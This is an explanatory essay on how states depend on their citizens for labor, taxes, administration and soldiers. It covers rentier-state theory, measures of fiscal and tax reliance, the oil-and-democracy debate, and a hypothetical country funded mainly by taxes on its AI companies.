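# Fiscal and economic indicators of declining state dependence on citizens

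## What does it mean for a state to depend on its citizens?

A state depends on its citizens to the extent that its government would lose output, revenue, administration or armed force if they stopped cooperating. A government that relies on income tax and a conscript army needs most of its adult population to work, pay tax and serve when called up, while one that sells oil abroad and hires foreign soldiers needs far fewer of them. Historians and political scientists have long argued that this dependence gives ordinary people some power over their rulers, and that rulers who are free of it have less reason to share authority.

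Much of the modern research concerns rentier states, which draw a large part of their revenue from abroad, usually from oil. *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* (Kubinec and Milner, 2022) describes the argument that oil brings in money without regular tax collection, so citizens have less to bargain with. AI has raised the same question because software and robots could in time do the work that governments now need people to do in offices, factories and armies. A government might then draw its income from the machines' owners, or own the machines itself, and have little to fear from a population that refused to cooperate.

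### What citizens supply

A state depends on its citizens first for production, since everything else draws on it. People work, run businesses and invest, and if enough of them strike, emigrate or work less, output falls. Ireland went through a slow version of this in the 1950s. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, reports that about 15 in every thousand residents left each year between 1956 and 1961, mostly from the countryside to British cities. Alarm at the losses led to a national economic plan in 1958, which no party opposed.

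A state also depends on its citizens for revenue, which they can withhold without disrupting the economy. For example, a shopkeeper can hide half his takings from the tax collector and keep selling bread. A government that loses revenue this way has to borrow, cut spending, print money or collect by force. How easily people can withhold taxes depends partly on what they own. Hirschman quotes Adam Smith's observation that landowners cannot hide or move their land, whereas owners of "stock", or movable capital, can do both.

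A state also depends on the people who keep its registers, assess its taxes and run its courts. If they stop, the government's orders are not carried out. Tilly (1985) writes in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that before the French Revolution, no European monarch ruling more than a small city-state could govern by armed force alone or afford a professional staff that reached ordinary subjects. Monarchs relied on landlords and justices of the peace, and gave them tax exemptions and honorific offices in return. This was risky because the same local notables could side with a rebellion.

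Soldiers and police defend the state abroad and enforce its orders at home, so a refusal to serve weakens its control over everyone else. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) revisits her study of who volunteered for twentieth-century wars. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers, while French speakers resisted. The French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they expected to receive orders in a language that not all of them spoke. Many also denied that the government had any right to conscript them unless an enemy invaded Canada.

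Rulers have looked for ways around these dependencies. Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, notes that an oil state needs only a few specialists to collect its main revenue and may import them, because foreigners are easier to control. For protection it often brings in foreign mercenaries, who are less likely to lead a coup. According to Tilly, many states that gained independence in the twentieth century acquired their armies from outside patrons, without the long struggle between rulers and ruled through which European states had built theirs, and these armies came to overshadow every other organization in the country.

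### The fiscal contract

The best-developed account of how a state's need for its citizens gives them power concerns taxes. Moore calls it the fiscal contract proposition and puts it, "very crudely", as the expectation that "tax states will tend toward accountable, representative government." A tax state gets most of its revenue from regular levies on private incomes and business, whereas earlier rulers lived on the surplus from their own estates. The proposition rests on a sequence of events that Moore reconstructs from histories of western Europe, especially England.

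The sequence begins with a ruler short of money, usually because of war. Rivals took over states that could not pay for an army or a fleet. Taking the money by force brought in little, because taxpayers resisted and collectors who used coercion could easily keep much of the proceeds. Merchants could also move their business. A London trader in Flemish cloth and Asian spices, for example, could go to Amsterdam or Antwerp. So the ruler gave representatives of the main taxpayers a say in what they paid and how he spent it, and in return they paid more readily. Merchants could then invest with a better idea of their future taxes, the ruler could plan on a steadier income, and an assembly of taxpayers had good reason to watch for waste. Peasants seldom got such terms, because land cannot be moved and the ruler could leave landlords, or contractors who collected taxes for a profit, to extract money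 from the people who worked it.

*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) turned the point about mobility into a formal model. A government that needs revenue may do well to defer to the policy preferences of the people it wants to tax, and those people may get a better bargain the more mobile their assets are. The idea goes back at least to Montesquieu. He welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace, because it compelled rulers to govern more wisely than they had intended. But the bargain favors people who can leave, and they need not be the majority. Hirschman, who collected passages like Montesquieu's, was less optimistic about his own time. He observed that by the 1970s owners of capital were using flight, or the threat of it, to fight off taxes on the rich and social reforms.

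After a state reaches an agreement with a few hundred representatives, it still needs the whole population to comply, and officials are not watching most of them. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. The law requires people to pay and the state can punish them if they do not, but they pay largely because they have confidence in the government and feel an obligation. A person who only trusts the government will comply if she believes it will make free-riders comply too. If she also thinks its authority is legitimate, she does not need that assurance. If she thinks it is neither trustworthy nor legitimate, she will comply only if coerced. When the state asks without compelling, as with volunteers in wartime, Levi uses the term contingent consent. Unwilling taxpayers cost a treasury more because they require far more inspectors.

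In Tilly's harsher account, rulers look more like racketeers than parties to a contract. They took men, food and money for their wars, and where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative institutions. Taxes could still be heavy. In Britain, the wars against Napoleon raised the tax burden from 15 to 24 percent of national income, nearly three times the French level.

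Heavy taxation in a country with a powerful parliament is hard to explain if parliaments arose because weak kings had to make concessions. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) argues that this usual account has the order of events wrong. The thirteenth-century English crown was already strong. It summoned nobles to Parliament, penalized those who stayed away, and commanded towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind their communities. Representation began as an obligation, and demands for rights came afterwards, from powerful people whom the crown was already taxing. In France, where social groups had enough autonomy to bargain hard, representation never became the organizing principle of the whole kingdom. The paper also rejects the American case as a precedent, because the British demand for taxes and the colonists' demand for representation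 led to a revolution.

This is a serious objection to the fiscal contract as an account of how parliaments began. It matters less when the theory is applied today, because nearly every country has a legislature and the open question is whether that legislature keeps its power. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may be key at those later stages. Moore has other doubts, noting that England already had a parliament and that its military strength lay in a navy, which was of little use for repressing the merchants who paid for it. He finds the theory more plausible than rigorously tested. He reports one modern comparison in its favor, Gerald Easter's study of Poland and Russia after communism. The Polish government taxed wages directly, which was difficult and met resistance at first, but it ended with more reliable revenue and a social pact with organized labor. The Russian government tried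 to bargain with the controllers of a few very large enterprises and then fell back on coercion. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the Polish case suggests that taxing wages can still give workers political influence.

### Need, consent and rights

Whether a government needs people is a separate question from whether they consent to its rule or whether it respects them. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses a simple game to identify when need does protect people. In the game, a government can take something worth 1 from a citizen, for instance by raising her taxes or removing a civil right. L is what her continued loyalty is worth to the government, and E is her payoff from withdrawing it, compared with 0 if she accepts the loss. Withdrawal, or "exit", can mean emigrating, moving savings or working less. She can also protest,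 which itself reduces her payoff.

If she protests and the government gives way, it has L. If it ignores her and she withdraws, it has the 1 that it took. If it ignores her and she stays loyal anyway, it has 1 + L, which is always its best result. The government therefore gives way only when L is greater than 1 and her threat to withdraw is credible, which requires E to be greater than 0. A government that can foresee this will not take the 1 from such a citizen in the first place.

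| | She can credibly withdraw (E > 0) | She cannot (E ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Her loyalty is worth more than what the government could take (L > 1) | The government leaves her benefit alone | The government takes it and she submits |
| Her loyalty is worth no more than that (L ≤ 1) | The government takes it and she withdraws | The government takes it and she submits |

East Germany's government needed its citizens badly and still repressed them. By 1961, Clark and colleagues write, its rulers had recognized that the economy relied on these citizens, who were leaving for the West in large numbers. Ireland was also losing people and responded with a development plan, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Most observers took the quiet that followed as a sign of a stable regime with little need of its people. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, East Germans could leave again,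 protesters filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government gave way. Clark and colleagues therefore warn against reading the silence of citizens in China or North Korea as proof that those governments can do without them. Hirschman mentions an older theory of slavery with a similar lesson, that landowners who need laborers may turn to bondage where open land would let the laborers leave and farm for themselves.

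The game also suggests why workers and investors fare differently. Even if a government depended equally on labor and capital, capital would usually have more influence, because it moves more easily. The model does not explain how people come to act together, because it assumes they already can. In practice, people sometimes organize because they cannot leave.

Governments also respect people they do not need. They pay pensions to people who have stopped working and educate children whose disabilities will keep them out of most jobs. Law, moral conviction and elections partly explain this. Clark and colleagues count political support as part of L, so their idea of dependence is wider than the four things described above. A voter who produces nothing and pays no tax still matters to a government that has to win her vote. But her protection depends on a rule that those in power might one day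 be able to change, and the fiscal contract is largely a theory about why they have tolerated such rules.

### Shares and replaceability

Most available statistics measure shares, such as the share of national income that goes to workers or the share of revenue that comes from taxes. But citizens' leverage also depends on how easily the government could get the same thing from another source. Suppose workers supply 60 percent of a country's income. They have a great deal of leverage if nobody else can do their work, because a general refusal to work would halt most of the economy. They have very little if a substitute is available at a similar cost. The share is 60 percent in both cases because it measures what workers supplied last year, not what would happen if they stopped.

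As a rough formula, a government loses s − r when a group refuses to supply s, where r is what the government could obtain elsewhere in time, after paying for the switch. If s is 60, the loss is 60 when r is 0 but only 5 when r is 55. The same reasoning applies to the game, where a substitute lowers L. If a citizen's loyalty is worth 3 to the government and a replacement would provide 2.5 of that, keeping her loyalty is worth only 0.5. This is less than the 1 that the government could take from her, so it no longer has a reason for restraint, even though she may still have the same job and salary.

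A group's small share of national income can also understate how much the state depends on it. The engineers who keep an electricity grid running earn a tiny part of national income, but no government could do without them for a week. How quickly they can be replaced matters too, since a replacement who needs five years of training is no help in a strike. A substitute for one thing citizens provide may also leave the state dependent on them for others. Oil money replaces taxes, but a ruler who has it still needs soldiers, and must either recruit them at home or spend some of the money on hiring foreigners.

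### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator moves before the change it helps to predict, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. Building permits, for example, lead construction, while unemployment often keeps rising after a recession ends. When citizens lose leverage, the shares they contribute will tend to lag, because employers keep staff until contracts run out, armies shrink as soldiers retire, and statistical offices publish their figures months or years later.

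Signs that citizens can be replaced may appear before the share of output, taxes or soldiers they supply falls. These signs might include a fall in the price of a machine that does a particular job, or a military exercise in which a unit manages with half its usual crew. They can also be false alarms, because trials fail and laws or unions may keep a workable substitute out of use. A sustained fall in a share is stronger evidence, but it may come after the citizens affected have lost much of their bargaining power. Bargaining power can also change while shares stay almost the same. East Germans regained theirs within months when Hungary opened its border in 1989, though the share of their country's output, taxes and soldiers that they supplied can hardly have changed.

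## When does a state live on rents instead of taxes?

Researchers have studied oil revenue more closely than any other substitute for taxes. They disagree about how much foreign money a state must receive to qualify as a rentier state and which kinds of money count.

### From Mahdavy to Beblawi

Rent is income from something scarce beyond what is needed to keep it in use. If a barrel of oil costs $5 to find and pump, including a normal return on the equipment, and sells for $100, the other $95 is rent. In the Middle East of the 1980s, rent made up 95 to 97 percent of receipts from low-cost oil and 80 to 85 percent even of those from high-cost oil, according to Thomas Stauffer's chapter in the Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The Rentier State* (1987).

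In the early twentieth century, Lenin and others used "rentier state" for European countries that lived on interest from loans to poorer ones. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He defined a rentier state as a country that regularly receives substantial external rent, meaning payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Oil exports were his main example, but he also counted Suez Canal tolls and the fees that oil companies pay to run pipelines across a country. He considered oil royalties rent, not merely compensation for using up a country's oil, because governments and companies made larger profits by fixing prices and exploiting monopolies. He also saw no significant connection between oil exports and the rest of the domestic economy.

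Mahdavy's definition left open who in the country receives the money. MERIP's *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986) applied the term to countries whose governments receive a large share of their revenue in this way. Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) then set out four criteria. First, rent must predominate in the economy. Every economy has some rent, and Beblawi gives no figure for predominance because he considers it a matter of judgment. Second, a substantial part of the rent must come from abroad. Third, only a few people may be involved in generating it, while the majority distribute or spend it. Fourth, the government must be its main recipient.

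Beblawi's criterion that only a few people generate the rent excludes some countries that live on foreigners' money. A country that earns most of its income from tourists is not a rentier state, in his view, if most of its people work in hotels, restaurants and transport, because they generate the income themselves. This holds even if the tourists come for its beaches, which are as much a gift of nature as an oilfield. He also thinks the government is the main recipient of the rent because so few people produce it. People who control so much wealth can use it to seize political power, or the political elite will take it from them without much disruption.

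The Arab oil states met all four criteria. Beblawi reports that oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and at least 95 percent of their exports. It contributed 60 to 80 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), but producing and distributing it employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labor force. A strike by all other workers would therefore have done little direct harm to government revenue.

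Egypt was a less clear case. Beblawi estimates that about 45 percent of its GDP came from oil, foreign aid, the Suez Canal, tourism and remittances from Egyptians working abroad, and he calls it a "semi-rentier" state. Aid counts as rent when foreign powers pay for a country's strategic position. Remittances fit less well, because migrants work for them and usually send them to their families. To attract money they could not simply collect, governments in this position offered tax exemptions and other incentives to migrants, foreign banks and the tourist trade. A country can therefore receive a lot of external income while its government still has to please the people who bring it in.

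### Allocation states and production states

Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 volume with Beblawi, focused more on how the source of revenue affects a government's priorities. He distinguished allocation states, which mainly distribute income from abroad, from production states, which live by taxing their domestic economies. If a $100 billion domestic economy grows by 10 percent, a government that collects a quarter of domestic income in taxes gains $2.5 billion a year, while one that lives on oil exports and taxes nothing at home gains no revenue. Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* quotes Luciani's conclusion that an allocation state has no need of an economic policy, and "all it needs is an expenditure policy."

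Gray thinks this description probably held in the Gulf from the 1950s to the mid-1980s, after which it became less accurate. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980, and its oil income per person never returned to the level of the 1970s, even during the boom of 2003 to 2008. Official unemployment was around 11 percent, and Gray puts the true rate at 15 to 20 percent or more. The government needed private employers to provide jobs that Saudis would accept, so it opened parts of the economy and joined the World Trade Organization in 2005. In the United Arab Emirates, Dubai built up trade, tourism and other non-oil businesses, and its neighbors copied it.

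Under what Gray calls "late rentierism," the state still draws much of its income from unproductive external sources and refuses to share real power, but it responds to some of what its people want. He argues that every state needs some legitimacy, and that oil money cannot buy an unlimited capacity for repression. Luciani later wrote that he had never meant rent to be the only explanation of politics in oil-producing countries. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* (2023) traces these revisions and concludes that the Gulf monarchies have nonetheless relied more heavily on rents since the Arab uprisings of 2011. Their diversification has therefore not yet turned them into production states, but it does suggest that a government can stop depending on its citizens for revenue and still worry about unemployed young men.

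### Four ways to measure reliance

Two ratios describe how a government pays for itself:

Fiscal reliance = 100 × (government revenue from oil, gas and minerals ÷ total government revenue)

Tax reliance = 100 × (taxes other than those on natural resources ÷ total government revenue)

Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2010) calculates fiscal reliance for 18 oil and copper producers, in principle from each country's first year of independence. It counts royalties, taxes on oil and mining companies, and the dividends and transfers that state-owned companies pay to the government. An oil company's income tax therefore raises fiscal reliance, even though the treasury records it as a tax. Fiscal reliance and the tax share of revenue need not add up to 100 percent, because foreign aid, canal tolls, fees and returns on investments belong to neither.

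State oil companies make it harder to tell when a state lives on rents. In 2018 the median company with available data passed on about a quarter of the money it collected to the government and kept the rest for its own activities. If such a company builds roads or hospitals for the government, the official budget understates how much the state depends on oil. Haber and Menaldo used company accounts where they could, partly to capture this kind of spending.

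Researchers also use two measures that leave out the government's budget. Resource income per head is the value of the oil, gas or minerals a country produces, divided by its population. Resource rents as a share of GDP are that value minus the costs of production, divided by GDP. The four measures can give very different impressions of the same country, as in these three invented cases:

| | Rich oil producer | Populous oil producer | Aid recipient |
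|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5 million | 100 million | 10 million |
| GDP | $400 billion | $300 billion | $40 billion |
| Value of oil produced | $50 billion | $30 billion | 0 |
| Cost of producing it | $10 billion | $6 billion | 0 |
| Government revenue | $200 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| – from oil | $40 billion | $18 billion | 0 |
| – from other taxes | $150 billion | $9 billion | $4 billion |
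| – from aid, fees and other sources | $10 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| **Oil income per head** | $10,000 | $300 | 0 |
| **Oil rents as a share of GDP** | 10% | 8% | 0 |
| **Fiscal reliance** | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| **Tax reliance** | 75% | 30% | 40% |

The rich producer has over 30 times as much oil income per head as the populous one, but its government relies far less on oil because it also taxes a large economy. The populous country's government collects only 3 percent of GDP in other taxes, so a modest oil industry pays for most of what it does. Oil rents as a share of GDP hardly distinguish the two. Foreigners may be paying for more than half of the aid recipient's budget, but it scores zero on every natural resource measure, and only its low tax reliance suggests that it depends on outside money.

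The two budget ratios are more useful than oil revenue per head for measuring a state's dependence on citizens, but revenue per head shows how much a ruler has to spend on keeping people content. In the table, the rich country's government receives $8,000 in oil revenue for each inhabitant. The populous country's government receives only $180, so it could not buy much loyalty with oil money even though it relies more on oil.

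Budget ratios can also change when nothing has changed between a government and its taxpayers. If the oil price falls and the populous country's oil revenue halves to $9 billion, its tax reliance rises from 30 to 43 percent, although nobody pays more tax. A series based on GDP has other problems. Stauffer argues that national accounts treat the sale of a finite stock of oil as ordinary income, and that conventional figures therefore overstated the national incomes of oil exporters by a factor of two to five.

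### Is there a threshold?

Later writers often credit Luciani with defining an allocation state as one that gets more than about 40 percent of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources. This cut-off is convenient for sorting countries, but it is best read as a convention because it does not follow from his argument about growth. If taxes rise in line with the domestic economy, 10 percent growth raises total revenue by 6.1 percent in a state that gets 39 percent of its revenue from abroad, and by 5.9 percent in a state that gets 41 percent. The government's interest in a productive population declines steadily as the foreign share rises, with no sudden drop at 40 percent or any other level.

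Behavior might still change abruptly at some level of income. For instance, a finance ministry could decide that the remaining taxes no longer justified the cost of collecting them, and close its local offices. Haber and Menaldo reasoned, similarly, that extra oil income might matter much more in a major producer such as Venezuela than in a minor one such as Belize, and might have begun to affect Venezuela's politics only once it became a major producer in the 1940s. To allow for this, they separated out the observations above each of three levels of oil income per head. The levels were $388, the average for all countries, including those with no oil; $971, the average for oil producers alone; and $2,954, one standard deviation above the average for all countries.

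These levels come from the distribution of oil income, and Haber and Menaldo had no political reason to expect a change at exactly those points. Comparing countries above and below a line can show whether oil affects the two groups differently, but to find where the effect begins, a researcher would have to try many lines and see which fitted best. There are also few countries at the top. The standard deviation implied by these figures is $2,566, more than six times the average, because a handful of countries have enormous oil incomes and most have little or none.

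A split by dollars per head also cannot test a rule about shares of revenue. In the table above, the populous producer is well over the 40 percent line but below all three of Haber and Menaldo's levels, while the rich producer is under the line but above all three levels. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that petroleum provided over 90 percent of the Kuwaiti government's income, yet Kuwait held lively parliamentary elections. So no level below 90 percent marks a point beyond which parliamentary politics always disappears. One country is weak evidence about the average effect of oil on accountability, which is a separate and much-disputed question.

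### A country that lives on its AI companies

The hardest cases for these definitions are countries whose wealth is produced domestically but by few people. A country's domestic AI companies might employ 2 percent of the workforce and pay 60 percent of all taxes. If the country had no oil or minerals, its fiscal reliance would be zero. Its tax reliance could be close to 100 percent, because corporate taxes count as ordinary taxes. On both ratios it would look the same as a country that funded itself by taxing the wages of millions of workers.

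Beblawi's criteria give a mixed result. AI companies employ as small a share of the workforce as oil did in the Gulf, though a fair count would add the people who build data centers, supply electricity and make chips. Whether rent predominates depends on costs. Oil that sells for 20 times what it costs to pump is almost pure rent, but an AI company may spend most of its revenue on chips and power, and only its profit above a normal return on that investment is rent. A government that owns an oilfield receives the rent first, whereas to get AI rent it has to tax companies whose owners can lobby, bargain or threaten to move.

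The country most clearly fails the requirement that rent come from abroad, at least if its AI companies sell mainly at home. Beblawi argues that even a large internal rent does not make a rentier economy. He reasons that internal rent is paid by one part of a productive economy to another, as tenants pay a landlord out of their harvest, so it cannot last without a vigorous productive sector and a productive class to support the rentiers.

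This reasoning assumes that internal rent requires production at home, and that production requires many people. The first assumption still holds with AI, since somebody or something must produce the goods that the companies' profits will buy. The second was safe in 1987, but it fails if machines can do most of the work. The country would then have a vigorous productive sector but a very small productive class, and the government could live on internal rent without needing most citizens to produce anything.

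Beblawi's account of the Gulf shows that a productive sector need not consist of citizens. Foreigners did much of the productive work there, and he describes them as "part of the labor force but not of the society." The oil states could import the labor they needed and withhold political rights from the workers. Robots and software would reduce a state's dependence on people further, because they could not return to a home country or withhold their work over wages.

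Citizens might still matter as customers. If households buy AI services out of their wages, the companies' profits depend on those wages, and a general strike would soon reduce the taxes the companies pay. But if households live on government benefits, their spending gives the government no financial reason to keep them content. If the government pays them $100, they spend it all on AI services, and $40 comes back in tax, the government is $60 worse off than if it had paid them nothing. Sales to foreigners, owners of capital or other automated companies would not depend on most citizens.

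A better test for such a country is therefore how much revenue the government would keep if most citizens stopped working. Once production needs few workers, the nationality of whoever pays the rent is a poor guide to this, and Luciani's distinction also becomes less informative. A government that taxes domestic AI companies has a production state's interest in growth, so it would want reliable electricity, secure data centers and a good supply of chips. But it would have much less financial reason to want a healthy and educated workforce.

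A government that got 60 percent of its taxes from a few AI companies might depend heavily on the companies' owners. Beblawi expected people who control a country's main source of wealth either to take political power or to lose the wealth to those who already hold it. The government and the owners would face the same contest, and most citizens would have little economic leverage over either side.

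## Does living on rents make rulers less accountable?

Every fiscal indicator of dependence rests on the claim that a government that doesn't need its citizens' money will give less attention to what they want. Researchers have tested this claim mainly on oil producers, and have mostly used a country's democracy score to measure accountability. The usual source is the Polity dataset, which rates countries on how they choose their chief executive, how competitive that choice is and what limits the executive faces. Such a score misses some of what Gray described in the Gulf, where rulers responded to unemployment without sharing power.

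### Ross's three mechanisms

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, took the claim beyond Middle Eastern studies and tested it on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He asked whether exports of oil, gas and coal, as a percentage of GDP, helped to predict a country's democracy score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, the year, and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports went with a score 0.035 lower on a scale from 0 to 10. A country with fuel exports of around 45 percent of GDP, as Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait had in 1995, would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a slightly larger effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect, which fits rentier theory, because farming employs many people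 and most of the income goes to private owners.

Ross drew three possible explanations from earlier case studies and theories of development, one of which he called the rentier effect. A government with oil money taxes lightly, spends generously and keeps independent groups from forming, so people have less reason to demand a say and fewer organizations through which to do it. Jill Crystal found, for example, that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. According to Laurie Brand, the reverse happened in Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s brought stronger demands for representation.

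Under the repression effect, people want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but their government can afford the security forces to deny it to them. The Republic of Congo's government used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. The modernization effect works through social change rather than through the government. Economic growth usually moves people into specialized jobs and keeps them in school longer, which makes them better at organizing and harder to replace. Oil can make a country rich without these changes in jobs and schooling.

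Ross tested these explanations by adding a measure of each to his model. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, for instance, it should matter less among countries with similar taxes, so the oil coefficient should shrink once the model includes taxes.

| Mechanism | Measure added | Its link with democracy | Change in the oil coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentier: low taxes | Share of revenue from taxes on goods, services, income and profits | Positive | 17% smaller |
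| Rentier: spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Negative | 7% smaller |
| Rentier: fewer independent groups | Government's share of GDP | Negative | None |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | Negative but weak | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Military personnel as a share of the labor force | Negative | 7% larger |
| Modernization | Eleven measures of jobs, schooling, health, media and urbanization | Mixed | Unclear |

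Taxes explained more of the oil effect than any other factor, but still only about one-sixth of it. The tax effect also faded when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one, whereas the spending effect was about as strong after three years.

Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension did not explain why. They did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce, so the extra money must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to pay or equipment. Such spending does not always keep a ruler in power. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before a revolution overthrew the shah in 1979.

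The evidence on modernization is the hardest to interpret. Countries with more people in industry were more democratic, but schooling, life expectancy and urbanization made no detectable difference. The employment figures covered only about 75 countries, and in those countries oil had no clear effect on democracy for employment to explain. Ross calls all his results on mechanisms suggestive rather than conclusive.

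### Comparing countries and following one over time

Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself in other years. Chance alone could easily have produced the remaining effect. Much of the later dispute is about this difference between methods.

Imagine two countries. One gets 80 percent of its revenue from oil and scores 1 out of 10 for democracy every year for 30 years. The other has no oil and scores 9 every year. If we compare the two, oil appears to be very bad for democracy. Comparing each country with its own past gives no evidence either way, because neither its oil revenue nor its democracy score ever changed.

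Comparisons between countries can mislead because oil producers often differed from other countries before they had any oil. Many are on the Arabian Peninsula, where most states are monarchies with small populations and a shared history. When Ross added a term for the peninsula to his model, the oil coefficient fell by about 60 percent, though it remained significant. He still could not measure all the other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden.

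The choice of comparison countries also depends on how income is measured. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) describes Michael Herb's 2005 challenge to Ross, who had compared oil states with other countries of similar income. Most rich countries without oil are democracies. Herb subtracted resource wealth from GDP, which in effect compared Kuwait with much poorer countries, many of them undemocratic. The negative link between resources and accountability then disappeared.

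Herb's comparison is the better guide to whether Kuwait would be more democratic if it had never found oil, because Kuwait would then also be poorer. Ross's is closer to showing what happens when a country stays equally rich but its government comes to rely on rents instead of taxes. An indicator of declining dependence is meant to detect the second kind of change, so Herb's result does more to weaken the claim that oil hinders democracy than to weaken the case for tracking where revenue comes from.

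Following one country over time controls for factors that don't change, such as its geography and colonial past, but it can hide a real effect. Prichard and colleagues point out that many resource-rich countries were already very undemocratic before the money arrived, so their democracy scores had little room to fall. If oil then kept those governments in power while their neighbors held elections, their scores would only stay flat. Revenue also jumps from year to year with the oil price, but few governments change their political institutions in response to one year's change in price.

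### Two centuries of data

Haber and Menaldo built data series going back as far as 1800 to observe countries both before and after they became major resource producers. They used four measures of resource reliance and found no consistent evidence that it makes countries less democratic.

The fiscal reliance series covers 18 countries, including Norway, Nigeria, Iran, Kuwait and Chile. To be included, a country had to have received at least 5 percent of its revenue from oil or minerals between 1972 and 1999, and to have available, sufficiently detailed budget records and a democracy score that changed at some point. The last condition makes sense for a study of change, because comparing a country with its own past is uninformative if its score never changed. But it excludes states that remained equally autocratic throughout, and oil may have mattered most in those states.

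Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 using the same data. As Prichard and colleagues summarize it, the harmful effect reappears after 1980 if the analysis allows three or five years for resource wealth to take effect. Andersen and Ross chose 1980 because many governments had nationalized their oil by then, after the price shocks of the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so a country could produce a lot of oil without its ruler becoming rich.

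Choosing a start date after seeing the whole series raises the risk of mistaking chance for a pattern, but there is a good historical reason for this date. The reply is less convincing against the fiscal reliance series, which already records what governments received rather than what companies pumped. Among those 18 countries, the correlation between fiscal reliance and resource income was only 0.65, so one accounts for less than half of the variation in the other. Production data therefore provide only a weak test of a theory about revenue.

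### Tax reliance measured directly

Prichard and colleagues tested that theory with better revenue figures for 159 countries between 1990 and 2010. They counted oil companies' taxes as non-tax revenue and left out foreign aid. By this measure, ordinary taxes supplied less than 60 percent of revenue on average in 29 countries. Only three of these, Venezuela, Botswana and Timor-Leste, averaged at least 50 out of 100 for democracy, compared with about half of all developing countries.

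The team then estimated the effect of tax reliance in several ways. Each result below is how many points higher a country's democracy score, out of 100, would be if its tax reliance were 10 percentage points higher. These estimates adjust only for income per head.

| Method | What it compares | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | All countries and years together | 0.4 | Yes |
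| Fixed effects | Each country with its own average | 0.03 | No |
| Difference GMM | Changes within countries | 0.3 | No |
| System GMM | Changes within countries and lasting differences between them | 1.8 | Yes |
| Mean group | Each country's own trend line, averaged over all countries | 1.4 | Yes |

GMM, the generalized method of moments, uses a country's earlier figures to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of democracy for a cause of it. The difference version uses only changes over time and, like fixed-effects models, shows no clear effect. The system version shows a strong effect because it also uses lasting differences between countries, which account for most of the variation. Prichard and colleagues think this is appropriate because the theory concerns what decades of reliance do to a country rather than what happens the year after a price rise. But the result then depends partly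 on the kind of comparison that Ross's critics distrust.

The mean group estimate is the best sign that taxes and democracy are also linked within countries. But the method cannot establish whether taxes support democracy or democracies collect more taxes, and Prichard and colleagues found evidence of influence in both directions. Most of the method's results also disappeared when they replaced the Polity score with other measures of democracy.

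They also ran Haber and Menaldo's model on their own data. Tax reliance had no significant effect, but higher non-tax revenue as a share of GDP lowered democracy in the long run. So the null result from the 18 countries does not fully hold in a larger sample, even with the same method.

The methods disagree most about the size of the long-run effect. Suppose a country's tax reliance falls from 91 percent, the average in Senegal, to 22 percent, the average in Nigeria. With a full set of controls, system GMM implies a score 11 points lower after a year. Democracy scores persist, though, and about 87 percent of any difference carries over from one year to the next, so the losses accumulate:

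Long-run effect = one-year effect ÷ (1 − persistence) = 11 ÷ (1 − 0.867) ≈ 82 points

That is most of the distance between full democracy and full autocracy. The mean group method gives a long-run effect of only 14 points for the same change. The larger figure is also fragile because it comes from dividing by a small number. If the true persistence were 0.90, which is well within the margin of error, the long-run effect would be 110 points on a 100-point scale. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

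### Does paying tax make people demand more?

A low tax share could weaken accountability because people who pay little tax make few demands, or because the ruler has other money to spend on supporters and police. To separate these possibilities, Prichard and colleagues split tax reliance into tax revenue and non-tax revenue, each as a share of GDP. Non-tax revenue lowered democracy in most of their tests. Tax revenue had no consistent effect, and in a few tests higher tax revenue was associated with less democracy. The statistical evidence is therefore stronger for the explanation based on rulers' other money than for the one based on citizens' demands.

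One reason may be that people object to poor value more than to taxes. Ross (2004) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test two versions of the idea that taxation leads to representation: that people demand a say whenever taxes rise, and that they do so when taxes rise relative to the services they receive. The data supported only the second. A government that doubles taxes and builds good schools may face less pressure than one that leaves taxes alone and lets the schools decay, a difference that a tax share does not capture.

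People have also resisted taxes without gaining representation. A revolt can drive out a tax collector without creating an assembly that can bargain over the next tax. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but that these never turned into pressure for democracy.

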